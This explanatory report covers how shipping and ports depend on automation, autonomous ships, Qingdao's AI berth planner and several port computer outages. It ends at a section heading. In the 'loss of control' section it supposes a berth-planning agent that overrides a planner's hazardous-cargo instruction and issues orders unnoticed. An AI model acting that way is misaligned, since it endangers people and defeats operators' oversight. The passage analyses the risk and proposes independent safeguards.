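# How shipping and other infrastructure depend on automated systems, and how AI could disrupt them

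## What do ships, ports and canals leave to automated systems?

Ships carry around 90 per cent of world trade by volume, according to Bąk's *The Transition of the Maritime and Port Industry Toward Automation*. This takes comparatively few people. A large container ship sails with a crew of about two dozen, and at the most modern terminals nobody sits in the yard cranes or drives the vehicles between them. Automated systems determine the ship's position, steer it, run its engines, plan its berth and track each container. Most of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, but a growing number rely on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here software that derives its behaviour from data.

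Governments count shipping as critical infrastructure, along with power grids, waterworks and air traffic control. When an automated system in any of these stops or acts wrongly, it affects people who have never heard of the system. Shipping is also vulnerable because much of its traffic passes through chokepoints, the straits and canals that carry a large share of trade and are costly to avoid. Most recorded failures came from electrical faults, malicious software or false satellite signals, and did not involve AI. Claims about what AI might do to shipping therefore rest partly on inference from other kinds of events, partly on models and partly on argument, which deserve different amounts of trust.

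### The control loop and the layers around it

Automated control is a loop in which a machine measures a process, decides and acts without a person making each decision. It needs a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In a ship's autopilot the sensor is the gyrocompass, the controller is a small computer, and the actuator is the hydraulic steering gear that turns the rudder. Many autopilots work by some version of a textbook formula:

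δ = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here δ is the rudder angle, e is the heading error (the ordered heading minus the measured one), and the three K's are constants that the installer tunes to the ship. The first term turns the rudder in proportion to the error, so with Kp at 1, a ship three degrees off its heading gets three degrees of rudder. The second term builds up while an error persists, which corrects for a steady push from the wind. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and keeps the ship from swinging past its course. Then the compass measures the heading again and the cycle repeats. The formula doesn't test whether the compass is right, so if the compass is off by five degrees, the autopilot will hold a course that is off by the same amount.

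Engineers distinguish operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that sense and move physical equipment, from information technology (IT), the office systems that store and send information. An IT failure usually causes a lost record or a delay, while an OT failure can jam a rudder or drop a load. The two are harder to separate in a port because OT often depends on instructions from IT, so a working crane stands idle if it doesn't receive a list of containers.

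Industrial engineers commonly arrange both kinds of technology in a hierarchy called the Purdue model. The US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) use it in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI is used in industrial networks. The table below follows their scheme and adds shipping examples.

| Level | What sits there | Example in shipping | AI the agencies place there |
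|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Gyrocompass, rudder hydraulics, crane motor | None as such; the devices supply training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Autopilot, generator controller, crane controller | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Engine control room screens, a remote crane desk | Models that warn of equipment trouble |
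| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | A terminal's equipment control system | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Booking, customs filing, email | Language models and AI agents for office work |

Separating the layers lets engineers guard the connections between them, so that an infected email account does not give an attacker direct access to a crane motor. The protection depends on how well each port guards those connections.

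The layers also use different kinds of software. Fixed-rule automation follows steps written in advance, such as stopping the engine if the oil pressure falls below a limit. An inspector can read and test these rules. Machine learning fits a model to past data and applies it to new cases, for instance to spot a fishing boat in a camera image. It handles patterns that nobody could write down as rules, but it can become less accurate when conditions differ from those in the training data. A large language model is a machine-learning model that takes requests and gives answers in ordinary language. Developers usually build some randomness into it, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

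CISA and ASD's ACSC find predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data that staff have exported from the OT network. The agencies judge that operators should almost certainly not let language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment. Agents are nonetheless coming into use closer to the machinery. *综合交通运输大模型智能体创新应用典型案例（第一批）* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Transport's first list of AI agents in transport, includes one for inspecting ships' engine rooms and one for SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea.

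### One container, from booking to delivery

A container of machine parts might travel from a factory near Qingdao, in northern China, through the Panama Canal to a warehouse on the east coast of the United States. At each step, an automated system makes a decision or carries out a task. This section's estimates of how much of this work people could do by hand are mostly judgements based on how the equipment works and on ordinary seamanship.

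A container's journey begins when the shipper reserves space in the carrier's booking system, which ties the container to a ship, a voyage and a port of discharge. The shipper also sends customs declarations ahead electronically. If the booking system is down, clerks can take bookings by telephone and email, but much more slowly. Electronic customs declarations are harder to replace, because the customs authority has to agree to accept another form, and a container that customs has not released stays in the port even if the cranes are working.

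At the terminal gate, cameras read the numbers of the truck and its container, a scale weighs the load, and software opens the barrier. *智慧港口数智化技术指南（第一版）*, an August 2026 guide to port technology from China's Ministry of Transport, puts such gates in the most mature of its three classes, for technology ready for general use. The other two are for technology suited to demonstration projects and technology that still needs a breakthrough. Without the gate system, clerks can check papers at the barrier, but they are slower. A gate's capacity depends on how many seconds each truck takes, so the queue grows into the surrounding roads.

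Behind the gate, software called the terminal operating system records where every container is and assigns berths, cranes, yard slots and trucks. At Qingdao's automated container terminal, it works with a separate equipment control system, and the algorithms choose a stacking position from more than 150,000 candidates, according to Port Technology's *Qingdao Port's automated terminal breaks container handling record*. The terminal operating system is the hardest system ashore to do without, because containers look alike and are stacked several high, and the one a customer wants may be at the bottom. A small terminal can carry on slowly with a recent printout and people who know the yard, but a large one that has lost its records has to search through tens of thousands of containers.

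Automated yard cranes and driverless vehicles then carry the container to the quay. China's Ministry of Transport considers automated yard cranes ready for general use, places driverless trucks inside the port among the demonstrations, and puts driverless trucks that share the road with outside traffic in the breakthrough class. When the software that directs driverless vehicles fails, they stop where they are. This is an easy fallback state, the condition of least risk that a system enters when it can no longer do its task. Manual fallback, in which people do the automation's work by hand, usually more slowly, is harder to arrange because an automated guided vehicle has no driver's seat. A terminal that still employs drivers can call on them, but one that doesn't would have to find both people and machines for them to drive.

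People are still involved in the work at the ship's side. The automated quay crane that the ministry describes moves itself along the quay, runs its trolley and picks up or sets down containers on the land side. The description does not include picking up or setting down containers on board, unlocking them on the ship or lifting hatch covers. Automatic lashing, the fastening of containers to the deck, is still in the breakthrough class.

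As the loaded ship leaves, a shore station called a vessel traffic service monitors it by radar and radio and warns or instructs it. At Yangshan, Shanghai's deep-water port, the maritime authority began a trial of an AI system for this work on 28 October 2025, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Yangshan Port enhances maritime traffic safety with AI-driven system*. Operators used to watch the screens, check each vessel's details and issue alerts themselves. The new system does these tasks and sorts traffic into 25 routes with six priority tiers. If the AI system fails, the operators can go back to watching the screens. If the whole traffic service fails, pilots and masters can still use radio and keep watch by eye, and the harbour master would probably space ships further apart or close the channel in fog.

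At sea, a ship follows a route from voyage-planning software, which accounts for weather forecasts, currents and fuel consumption. A master without it can plan with charts and broadcast forecasts, and the loss is mainly fuel and time. Satellite positioning (GNSS, the family of systems that includes GPS and China's BeiDou) matters more, because several other systems rely on the position and exact time it provides. The electronic chart uses the position to plot the ship, the Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts it with the ship's identity and course, and the autopilot steers by it when set to follow a track rather than just a heading.

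A wrong position therefore reaches the chart, the broadcast and the rudder together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems. The cause may be jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal, or spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. Officers can work out the ship's position from radar ranges and compass bearings near land, or with a sextant in the open ocean if they have kept up the practice, but they must first notice that something is wrong. Ports depend on satellites too. China's Ministry of Transport, for example, bases the positioning of port equipment on the BeiDou satellite system.

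The other navigation aids have more direct substitutes. If an electronic chart fails, the crew can use a second one or a paper chart. Radar, radio and a lookout can replace AIS, though a lookout cannot read a distant ship's name and destination. A helmsman can replace the autopilot. Modern bridges combine these functions in an integrated navigation system. HAV Group (2025), whose subsidiary supplies such systems, says that radar, electronic chart, autopilot, alarms and sensor data share a single interface. This reduces the officer's workload, but it also gives a fault in one part more ways to spread to the others.

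A ship's engine control system adjusts the fuel supply to reach the engine speed ordered from the bridge, while the power management system starts and stops generators to match demand and disconnects less important equipment when supply runs short. Fuel pumps, cooling pumps and steering gear all need electricity, so a blackout can disable propulsion and steering together. Engineers can run the main engine from controls beside it, connect generators by hand at the switchboard and work the steering gear from the compartment above the rudder. Doing so takes minutes, which a ship has in mid-ocean but may not have in a harbour channel.

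At Panama the ship needs a transit slot, which the carrier reserves through the canal authority's booking system, and working locks, whose gates and valves are operated electronically from a control room. If the booking system fails, the authority can fall back on a list and the order of arrival. Carriers would quarrel over priority, but the locks would still work. If the lock controls fail, ships wait until technicians restore the controls or staff can work the machinery locally. The Suez Canal has no locks, and ships pass through it in convoys, so traffic control matters most there.

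On arrival, the sequence runs in reverse. In Bąk's description, a ship sends its expected arrival time, route, cargo and berth requirements ahead to the traffic service and the port's management system. Its customs, immigration and quarantine declarations have already been filed, and an AI-driven system assigns the berth. Some of what Bąk describes is everyday practice, and some, such as autonomous tugs, is where the industry may go. A crane then moves the container of machine parts off the ship, and it waits in a yard slot until customs releases it and a truck takes it out through the gate.

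### How many terminals and ships are automated

In 2025, 76 of about 850 container terminals of relevant size had some form of automated operation, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*. They made up 9.0 per cent of terminals but 14.7 per cent of terminal area, because automation pays best on large sites. The inventory is probably incomplete, and related counts differ slightly: Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* has 77, and the categories in Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* add up to 75.

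Rodrigue counts 49 semi-automated terminals, where the cranes in the stacking yard work by themselves. At 16 fully automated terminals, the vehicles also work by themselves. A further 10 are completely automated, with quay cranes that are also automated or remotely controlled. The completely automated group has grown fastest since 2021, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy.

These figures cover only machines that move without drivers. A terminal where people drive every crane may still rely on a terminal operating system for each instruction, and its drivers will have to stop work if that system fails. The share of terminals that depend on software is certainly much higher than 9 per cent, though these counts do not measure it.

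Autonomous ships are rarer. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls them maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). IMO (2018) defined a MASS as a ship that can operate, to a varying degree, independently of human interaction. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists the four degrees of autonomy that the agency distinguished for a review of its own rules. At degree one, seafarers are on board and in charge, and some operations run automatically. At degree two, people control the ship from another location, but seafarers aboard can take over. At degree three, people control the ship remotely with nobody aboard. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* describes degree four as a fully autonomous ship that makes decisions and acts on its own.

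Japan has four such ships in commercial service, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances the programme behind them. They are a ferry for up to 500 passengers, a 174-metre roll-on roll-off cargo ship, and two coastal container ships of 135 and 65 metres. The Japanese transport ministry certified their navigation systems after trial voyages. Staff ashore support the ships from two remote operations centres, where people can supervise or steer ships. One centre is in a trailer that can be moved after an earthquake or other disaster. The foundation calls the ferry's navigation "Level 4-equivalent", which is different from the IMO's degree four. The level comes from the scale for self-driving cars and means a voyage without human intervention in designated waters. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on the programme, notes that the approval applies only under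 certain conditions. The ferry still has a crew, and its operator plans to fully use the autonomous functions after more experience with the system, according to Science Japan.

China's best-known autonomous ship is the Zhi Fei, a small electric container ship that has run between Qingdao and nearby Dongjiakou since April 2022. It can sail under its crew, under remote control or autonomously. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026) reports the operator's figures of 353 voyages in 2025 and a crew 30 per cent smaller than a conventional ship's. The Zhi Fei did not dock autonomously until February 2026.

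The Norwegian electric vessel Marit was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but it still carried two people while awaiting final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. Norwegian developers want one shore crew to watch several ships and look more closely at any that needs help. If several need help at once, another shore crew takes some of them. This plan suits problems that affect one ship at a time, but a common-cause failure, such as a lost communications link or a bad software update, would require a spare crew for every ship.

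Together these make half a dozen named ships carrying cargo or passengers, though the list covers only reported cases and may be incomplete. There have also been trials. In Rotterdam, an inland container vessel navigated through the port in a demonstration of autonomous shipping, as The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports. In the United States, Coast Guard port captains have received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024, according to Von Ah (2025), *Coast Guard*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office that describes use of the technology as "not widespread". Larger totals include more than cargo and passenger ships in service. MarineLink cites 825 commercial designs and prototypes on offer, including underwater vehicles and gliders. The nearer-term market is for small craft that survey the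 seabed or inspect cables.

AI is spreading faster as an assistant on ordinary ships. Avikus (2026), a South Korean supplier, reports more than 100 retrofits of its navigation systems on large commercial vessels, and IoT M2M Council's *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* puts cumulative orders for one of them, HiNAS Control, above 500. Some of the ordered systems may not be in service yet, and the world merchant fleet has more than 100,000 vessels. According to Avikus' *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance*, HiNAS Control assists the crew by recognising surrounding vessels, calculating a route and directly controlling heading and engine speed. A ship with this system is at degree one on the IMO's scale, the same as a ship with a simple autopilot.

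Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that the four degrees of autonomy helped to begin the discussion but now hold it back, and that people should think about operations instead. gCaptain still uses the degrees to explain the IMO's new, voluntary MASS Code. Ships in service partly support Shahbakhsh's argument. The Zhi Fei can switch from crewed to remote to autonomous navigation without any change to its hull or equipment, so a single degree describes part of a voyage better than it describes the ship. To judge what happens in a failure, it is useful to know which functions the software controls at that moment and who is near enough to take over. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret the sound signals or marine radio calls that ships use to avoid each other, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for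 Autonomous Ships* (2026).

### Qingdao's berth planner

Planning berths is hard. Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, told Arab News that twenty ships can come alongside in about 2.4 quintillion different orders (20 factorial), even before considering cranes, yard space or trucks. At Qingdao, planners used to combine 132 variables for arriving ships by hand and revise the plan several times a day, because one changed arrival could upset all the others.

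Since November 2025 an AI agent has done much of this work in the port's Qianwan area. It takes in ship schedules, tides and other constraints and produces a plan within seconds, according to People's Daily Online's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment*. The Qingdao newspaper report by 郭, 吴 and colleagues (2025) describes the agent passing the plan to the terminal operating system and a coordination system. Work orders and equipment instructions then go out automatically, and machines move into position, check themselves and start. The port built its agents on a large AI model, though neither account explains which part of a berth plan comes from that model and which from conventional optimisation. The agent handles dry bulk, and both reports use a ship carrying iron ore as their example. Success with dry bulk does not establish that the same approach would work for container berths,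 which are a related problem.

The port puts the agent's accuracy at about 80 per cent. People's Daily Online calls this "berthing accuracy" and 郭 and colleagues call it the rate of correct berth arrangement, but neither defines it. It could be the share of ships that berthed where and when the plan had them, the share of proposals that planners accepted without change, or the rate of agreement with plans people had drawn up for the same ships. These measure different things, since a planner in a hurry may accept a poor proposal, and a good plan may fail because a ship is late.

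If the 80 per cent refers to each ship's entry in the plan, and errors are independent, a plan for ten ships would be entirely correct with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, since one late ship delays the next. If the 80 per cent refers to whole plans, the agent is much more reliable.

The figure does not measure safety, however it is interpreted. It does not distinguish an ore carrier that waits an extra hour from one sent to a berth too shallow for it. It also does not compare the agent with the planners' own record or show how often staff overrule it. Park would judge such systems by waiting time offshore, turnaround, crane productivity, safety incidents and how often staff override the recommendations, all against a baseline that allows for traffic and season. He also warns that experienced planners use unwritten safety criteria,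 such as which ships should not be next to one with hazardous cargo. He would make critical safety requirements fixed constraints and leave the final decision to people.

It is unclear whether Qingdao does so. People's Daily Online reports that an AI system, not people, managed the ore carrier's berthing, but the port manager it quotes says only that the agent reduces the planners' workload. Neither report mentions a planner approving the plan before the instructions go out. Later steps offer some protection, because a master and normally a pilot bring the ship in, and they can refuse a berth. *Qingdao Port Almost Runs Itself* (Sun and Song, 2025) reports that one remote operator now controls two unloading cranes, so a person still watches the unloading but has twice as much to watch.

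China's Ministry of Transport seems similarly cautious. In its guide, nine months after the agent went into operation, the ministry placed berth scheduling by optimisation algorithms among the demonstrations but put AI agents for berth planning in the breakthrough class. That class also includes automatic mooring, which has been in commercial service at Qingdao's container terminal since 1 January 2026, according to Port Technology's *Qingdao Port launches vacuum‑based automated mooring system*. A technology in the breakthrough class can evidently be in use at one advanced port and still be some way from general use.

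### Three meanings of "loss of control"

People use "loss of control" for three different events in automated systems. In the first, the controller fails. For example, the container ship Dali lost electrical power and propulsion while leaving Baltimore in March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Nobody had attacked the ship and no AI was involved.

In the second case, an intruder takes over the controller. In July 2023 ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the owner pays, disabled the terminal system at the Japanese port of Nagoya and stopped container work for more than two days. The intruders stopped the work by denying operators the use of the system, without steering any cranes.

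In the third sense, an AI system acts outside its instructions. For lack of a real example, suppose a planner tells a berth-planning agent to keep a berth empty beside a ship with hazardous cargo, but the agent, whose goal is to reduce waiting time, assigns the berth anyway and sends out the work orders. If the agent had obeyed the planner but made a bad plan because it misjudged the tide, that would be a failure of the controller, which belongs to the first sense.

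A blackout is obvious to staff. An intruder may hide, but security staff can look for a login or a program that should not be there. The agent in the example uses its own account and sends valid orders over the normal channel, so nothing looks out of place until somebody compares the orders with the instruction. Because staff may not notice a problem in time, engineers add safety functions, which are separate protective actions that work even if the main controller is wrong. One example is the trip that stops a ship's engine when its oil pressure falls. For the berth, the equivalent would be a fixed rule in another system that rejects any order for the empty berth. The rule would have to run where the agent cannot change it.

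## What happens when a port's computers stop?

Since 2017, malicious software, failed storage devices and a faulty server have stopped computers at ports. In one case the operator itself cut the connection to keep an intruder out. Most of the details come from operators, who have a reason to reassure their customers, and from reporters writing in the first few days.

### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

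On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya infected A.P. Moller-Maersk, the Danish group that owns the carrier Maersk Line and the port operator APM Terminals. According to Maersk (2017), it entered through a program for filing taxes in Ukraine and made the group's applications and data unavailable. The company shut down other systems as a precaution. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* reports that the software first infected a computer in Odessa and spread from there across the whole network. The CIA later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*.

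Accounts differ on how many of APM Terminals' 76 terminals the attack disrupted. Two days after the attack, Maersk announced that most of its terminals were operating, some of them slowly, and that it could not yet say how many sites were affected, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Recovering From Cyberattack; Most Port Terminals Now Operational*. The next day, APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017) named ten terminals that were recovering or still impaired. These company statements contradict Help Net Security's *Maritime cybersecurity is the iceberg no one sees coming*, which reports that all 76 shut down.

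The figure of 17 comes from the Dutch broadcaster RTV Rijnmond, which Sterling and Saul's *Cyber Attack Hits 17 APM Container Terminals* cited the day after the attack. The Maritime Executive's *APM-Run Terminal May Have Had Cyber Loopholes* (2017) also gives 17 and lists a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, that is not among the company's ten. The true number was therefore probably at least 11, and 17 is plausible. The figure of 76 could be right only if it includes terminals that lost some office systems but kept moving cargo.

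Crews kept full control of Maersk's ships throughout the attack. On shore, it did not affect the physical loading of goods, but it prevented staff from creating arrival notices and getting customs clearance, which led to congestion, according to Maritime Professional's *Maersk*. Fortune (2017) reported that exporters and importers did not know where their cargo was.

That description does not fit Maasvlakte II, the group's fully automated terminal in Rotterdam, where every crane stood idle days after the attack. The group's older terminal nearby partially reopened on the afternoon of 30 June. Its cranes operate independently, so staff could handle containers manually, according to DutchNews.nl's *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017). Port Strategy's *APMT terminals re-open after cyber crash* reports that Maasvlakte II opened its gate to trucks first, and that work on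 ships and trains was expected to start on 6 July. Only one ship berthed there between 28 June and 6 July, according to Offshore Energy's *2M Partners Divert Ships from APMTR*.

Working by hand thus put the older terminal about six days ahead, but it was less productive than usual. It did not declare itself fully operational until 11 July, according to Offshore Energy's *APM Terminals Port Elizabeth Still Affected by Cyber Attack*. Even then, Maersk Line and its partner MSC, another large carrier, arranged to send four ships to a competitor's terminal between 27 July and 17 August to avoid delays.

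The two carriers also had to exchange information about the ships they shared. MSC's *Customer Update* (2017) describes how they found other ways to send load lists, which name the containers to be loaded, and bay plans, which show where each container sits aboard. A bay plan is easier to replace than the yard record because it covers one ship and people can send it as a file, whereas the yard record changes with every crane movement.

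Technicians restored the core systems of Maersk Line and APM Terminals before other applications, according to Maritime Professional's *Maersk Expects Client Business Back to Normal by Monday* (2017). The Pier 400 terminal in Los Angeles was closed from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). In Maersk's *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), chief executive Søren Skou told investors that volumes were back to normal after two weeks and that the group had lost access to its data but had not lost any data.

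Skou put the cost at $200 million to $300 million, made up of lost revenue, extra operating costs and rebuilding IT systems. The group later narrowed the range to between $250 million and $300 million in its annual report, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. That is about 3 per cent of the group's revenue for one quarter, and it excludes the losses of customers whose goods arrived late.

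It is unclear how well the group had separated its office network from its terminal systems. The Maritime Executive reports that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant alleged that the terminal operating system at Maasvlakte II had no firewall separation as late as 2015. APM Terminals would not confirm this and said it had many layers of firewall protection.

### Houston, 2021, and Charleston, 2024

Two American ports stopped without a cyberattack. At one of them, Houston, staff found before the truck gates opened on 27 July 2021 that the storage devices supporting all the applications for two container terminals had failed. They switched to a backup set and had the gates open by 10 a.m., but the backup failed at noon. The Maritime Executive's *Houston’s Container Operations Suspended due to Hardware Failure* (2021) reports that the port's director blamed hardware and ruled out a cyberattack.

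Two sets rarely fail within hours of each other by coincidence, so the failures probably had a common cause, perhaps a defect in both sets or damaged data that staff had copied from one to the other. The port did not identify a common cause at the time.

The terminals could keep working on ships already at berth, but they could not start on new ones or let trucks through the gates. By the second day, more than a dozen cargo ships were anchored outside, though some may have been waiting for other reasons. Staff had the replacement hardware by then, but configuring it and restoring the systems took time. The port planned longer gate hours and weekend opening to catch up.

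Charleston had a similar stoppage in May 2024, when a software fault disabled a server. Dockers could keep working on three ships already at the main terminal, but nobody loaded containers onto trucks, according to The Maritime Executive's *Software Issue Causes South Carolina to Close Charleston and Inland Ports* (2024). The port first expected to reopen at 10 a.m. on Monday, but postponed this to noon, then 2 p.m., then Tuesday morning. The gates opened on Tuesday afternoon, after nearly two days, according to FITSNews' *Port Of Charleston Reopens After ‘Software Issue’* (2024). Such postponements make an outage worse for truck companies, which may send drivers to a closed gate.

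Crews at both ports kept loading and unloading ships, probably because they already had the plans for those ships and a large ship takes many hours to finish. But a truck driver comes for one particular container. Without the terminal's records, the gate clerk cannot tell where the container is, whether customs has released it or whether this driver is entitled to take it.

### Nagoya and DP World Australia, 2023

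Nagoya, Japan's largest port by cargo volume, ran its five container terminals on a single system, according to CPO Magazine's *Largest Japanese Port Suffered a Russian Ransomware Attack Halting Cargo Operations* (2023). One infection could therefore stop them all. At about 6.30 a.m. on 4 July 2023, workers found that they could not start the system, according to INCIBE's *Japan's largest port suffers ransomware attack* (2023). Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan’s Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack* (2023) reports that a criminal group called LockBit 3.0 demanded a ransom to restore it, and that a message announcing the infection was sent to a printer.

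MCAC's *Japan's largest port hit with ransomware attack* reports that the port of Nagoya stopped handling containers that arrived by trailer. Staff hoped to restart the system at 7.30 a.m. on 6 July, but they had a large amount of data to recover and check for viruses. About 60 people were re-entering data that the attack had destroyed, according to MSSP Alert. Lloyd's List's *Japan's largest port Nagoya gradually resumes operation after hacker attack* reports that the system was back online at about 7 a.m. on 5 July and that several terminals were due to resume after 3 p.m. on 6 July. The two restart times could both be right if the system was running before its data were complete. On the Lloyd's List schedule, the terminals stood still for at least 56 hours. Within the week, the disruption had also reached Toyota, which planned to suspend a packaging line for export parts (BeyondMachines,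 2023).

On 10 November 2023, DP World Australia, which manages about 40 per cent of the goods entering and leaving the country, found an intruder in its network and disconnected from the internet. This blocked further access but also closed its ports in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle, according to Cyber Daily. Work probably stopped because terminals exchange bookings, customs releases and cargo lists with outside companies all day.

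DP World Australia tested its main systems on Sunday night and resumed work at 9 a.m. on Monday, according to Maritime Professional's *DP World Australia Back Online After Cyber Incident* (2023). SBS News' *DP World* reports that the company expected to move about 5,000 containers that day, but the stoppage had delayed 30,000. Verdict reports that the stoppage did not affect supplies to the major supermarkets. A security researcher linked the break-in to Citrix Bleed, a known flaw in remote-access equipment, but Dark Reading's *Australian Ports Resume Operation After Crippling Cyber Disruption* presents the link as unconfirmed.

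DP World's staff had to decide whether to close without knowing how much harm the intrusion might do. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they chose well, because they cannot observe the damage that the closure may have prevented. The length of such a stoppage depends partly on what the intruder did and partly on how long the operator takes to trust its systems again.

### North Carolina, 2026

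North Carolina Ports, which runs two deepwater ports and an inland terminal, detected a cyberattack on 4 August 2026. It opened its gates at 8 a.m. the next day, warned truckers of delays and said that morning it had contained the breach, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports*. Staff temporarily processed cargo by hand, according to Gulf News' *US ports under cyber siege as hacking attempts surge*. The authority described a "systems-wide outage" but did not say which systems it had lost.

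The ports' size and cargo may have helped. Wilmington, the container port of the two, typically has just over 5,000 container movements a week through its gate, or about 1,000 per working day, which clerks might be able to process on paper. The ports also handle a lot of bulk cargo, such as farm and forestry products. Individual tonnes of grain don't need their own records because they are interchangeable.

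If digital systems fail at Corpus Christi, a Texas port that exports crude oil, the harbour master's office plans to coordinate ships with two-way radios, binoculars, paper records and hand signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Largest US Oil Export Hub Faces Hundreds or Thousands of Daily Cyberattack*. These methods could keep tankers moving, but they would not help anyone find a container in a yard.

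### How a terminal recovers its data and its yard

To recover, staff first isolate the infected or broken computers, repair or replace them, and restore software and data from backups. In most cases, the only fix for NotPetya was to erase each infected computer's hard drive. At Maersk, the attack disrupted more than 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to Help Net Security. After an attack, staff also have to check the recovered data, as staff did at Nagoya, because a backup may contain the same malicious software.

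A backup shows where containers were in the yard when it was made, but not where they moved afterwards. Suppose a terminal makes 7,500 container moves a day, the figure a source at the South African port of Durban gives for its yard, and its last good backup is four hours old. At an even pace, the backup is missing about 1,250 moves. Somewhat fewer containers are out of place, because some moved more than once, but staff have to find them all. They can trace them through gate receipts, ships' bay plans and crane logs if these survive elsewhere. Otherwise they have to walk through the yard reading container numbers.

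Errors in the record of where containers are also spread. To reach a container chosen at random from a stack five high, a crane has to move an average of two others to new slots, since there may be anything from none to four on top. If staff work by hand during an outage and do not write down every move, the record becomes less accurate while technicians are trying to restore it. Closing the gate helps because much of the yard then stays as it was.

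A port may return to normal well after its computers do, because the terminal still has to deal with full stacks, waiting ships and a queue of trucks once the record is reliable again. Releasing import containers first, as Maasvlakte II did, makes room for the next ship's cargo.

### Durban, 2026: software or machines?

People disagree about whether computers were to blame for delays at the port of Durban. Estimates of Durban Gateway Terminal's share of South Africa's containers range from 40 to 60 per cent. International Container Terminal Services Inc (ICTSI), a Philippine company, has run the terminal with the state-owned Transnet since January 2026. In mid-August the terminal moved to a new version of its terminal operating system, Navis N4. The changeover was supposed to take 12 hours, but cargo came to a standstill as staff transferred the data, and delays continued for more than a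 month, according to Daily Maverick's *Durban’s latest port crisis fuels doubt in Transnet tie-up with private sector* (2026).

From 14 August to 10 September, the terminal handled about 30 per cent less cargo than its average for the previous four months, according to the freight forwarders' figures. Trains took away about 233 containers a day, down from 477 before the crisis. Daily Maverick's *Port in peril* (2026) reports that in early October ships were spending an average of 251 hours at anchor and 127 hours at berth. Daily Maverick's *Durban Gateway Terminal sweats as Transnet juggles port duties* (2026) reports that late that month ships still waited about 12 days, and that the terminal was aiming for 3,400 moves a day when it needed 5,000 to clear the queue within a month.

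The car-parts maker Metair flew in components to keep its customers' assembly lines running. The Citizen reports that the company expects the disruption to cost 20 to 25 per cent of its previous year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

Customers put much of the blame on Navis. But a source inside ICTSI, who asked not to be named, told The Citizen that the changeover went smoothly but coincided with wet weather and the breakdown of about half the machines that move containers in the yard. According to the source, the yard also had no Wi-Fi when ICTSI took over, which made it hard to keep the record of container positions up to date, and work improved immediately once the company installed wireless coverage along with the new software. Transnet maintains that it handed over a fully operational terminal after investing about R1.5 billion in 18 months, according to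 Briefly News' *Durban Port Delays Threaten Christmas Goods and Essential Medicines*. The same report quotes a business representative who blames a new truck-booking system, although in October the terminal was still only planning to replace its old system.

All of them have an interest in the answer. The timing supports the customers, since volume fell around the time of the changeover. The length of the crisis supports the source at ICTSI. The terminal was already blaming a shortage of equipment on 26 August, when it declared the new system stable, and The Citizen dates the start of the backlog to July, before the changeover. The number of moves per working machine would help settle the matter, because a software problem should reduce it, while breakdowns alone should leave it roughly unchanged. The figures in the press are for containers and waiting times, which get worse in either case.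 On this evidence, the changeover probably caused or deepened the first drop, and the lack of working machines kept the terminal from catching up.

### The stoppages compared

| Case | Cause | Duration | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Malicious software, plus precautionary shutdowns | Days at most affected terminals; two weeks until volumes were normal | Many workarounds; in Rotterdam the older terminal could work by hand |
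| Houston, 2021 | Storage devices failed, then their spares | Still closed on the second day | Ships already at berth only |
| Nagoya, 2023 | Ransomware | More than two days | None reported for trucks; about 60 people re-entered data |
| DP World Australia, 2023 | Intrusion, then the operator's own disconnection | About three days | None reported |
| Charleston, 2024 | Software fault on a server | Nearly two days | Ships already at berth only |
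| North Carolina, 2026 | Cyberattack, details undisclosed | Gates open the next morning, with delays | Cargo processing by hand |
| Durban, 2026 | Disputed: new software or broken machines | Slow working for more than three months | None reported; the new software stayed in use |

A terminal can stop when it loses the record of where its containers are, even if its cranes still work. Houston and Charleston are the clearest examples, because their cranes kept serving ships while the gates stayed shut. If the source at ICTSI is right, Durban had the opposite problem, with a working record but too few machines to move the containers.

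As far as anyone has reported, no AI system caused any of these stoppages.

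## What happens when a ship loses its controls or its position?

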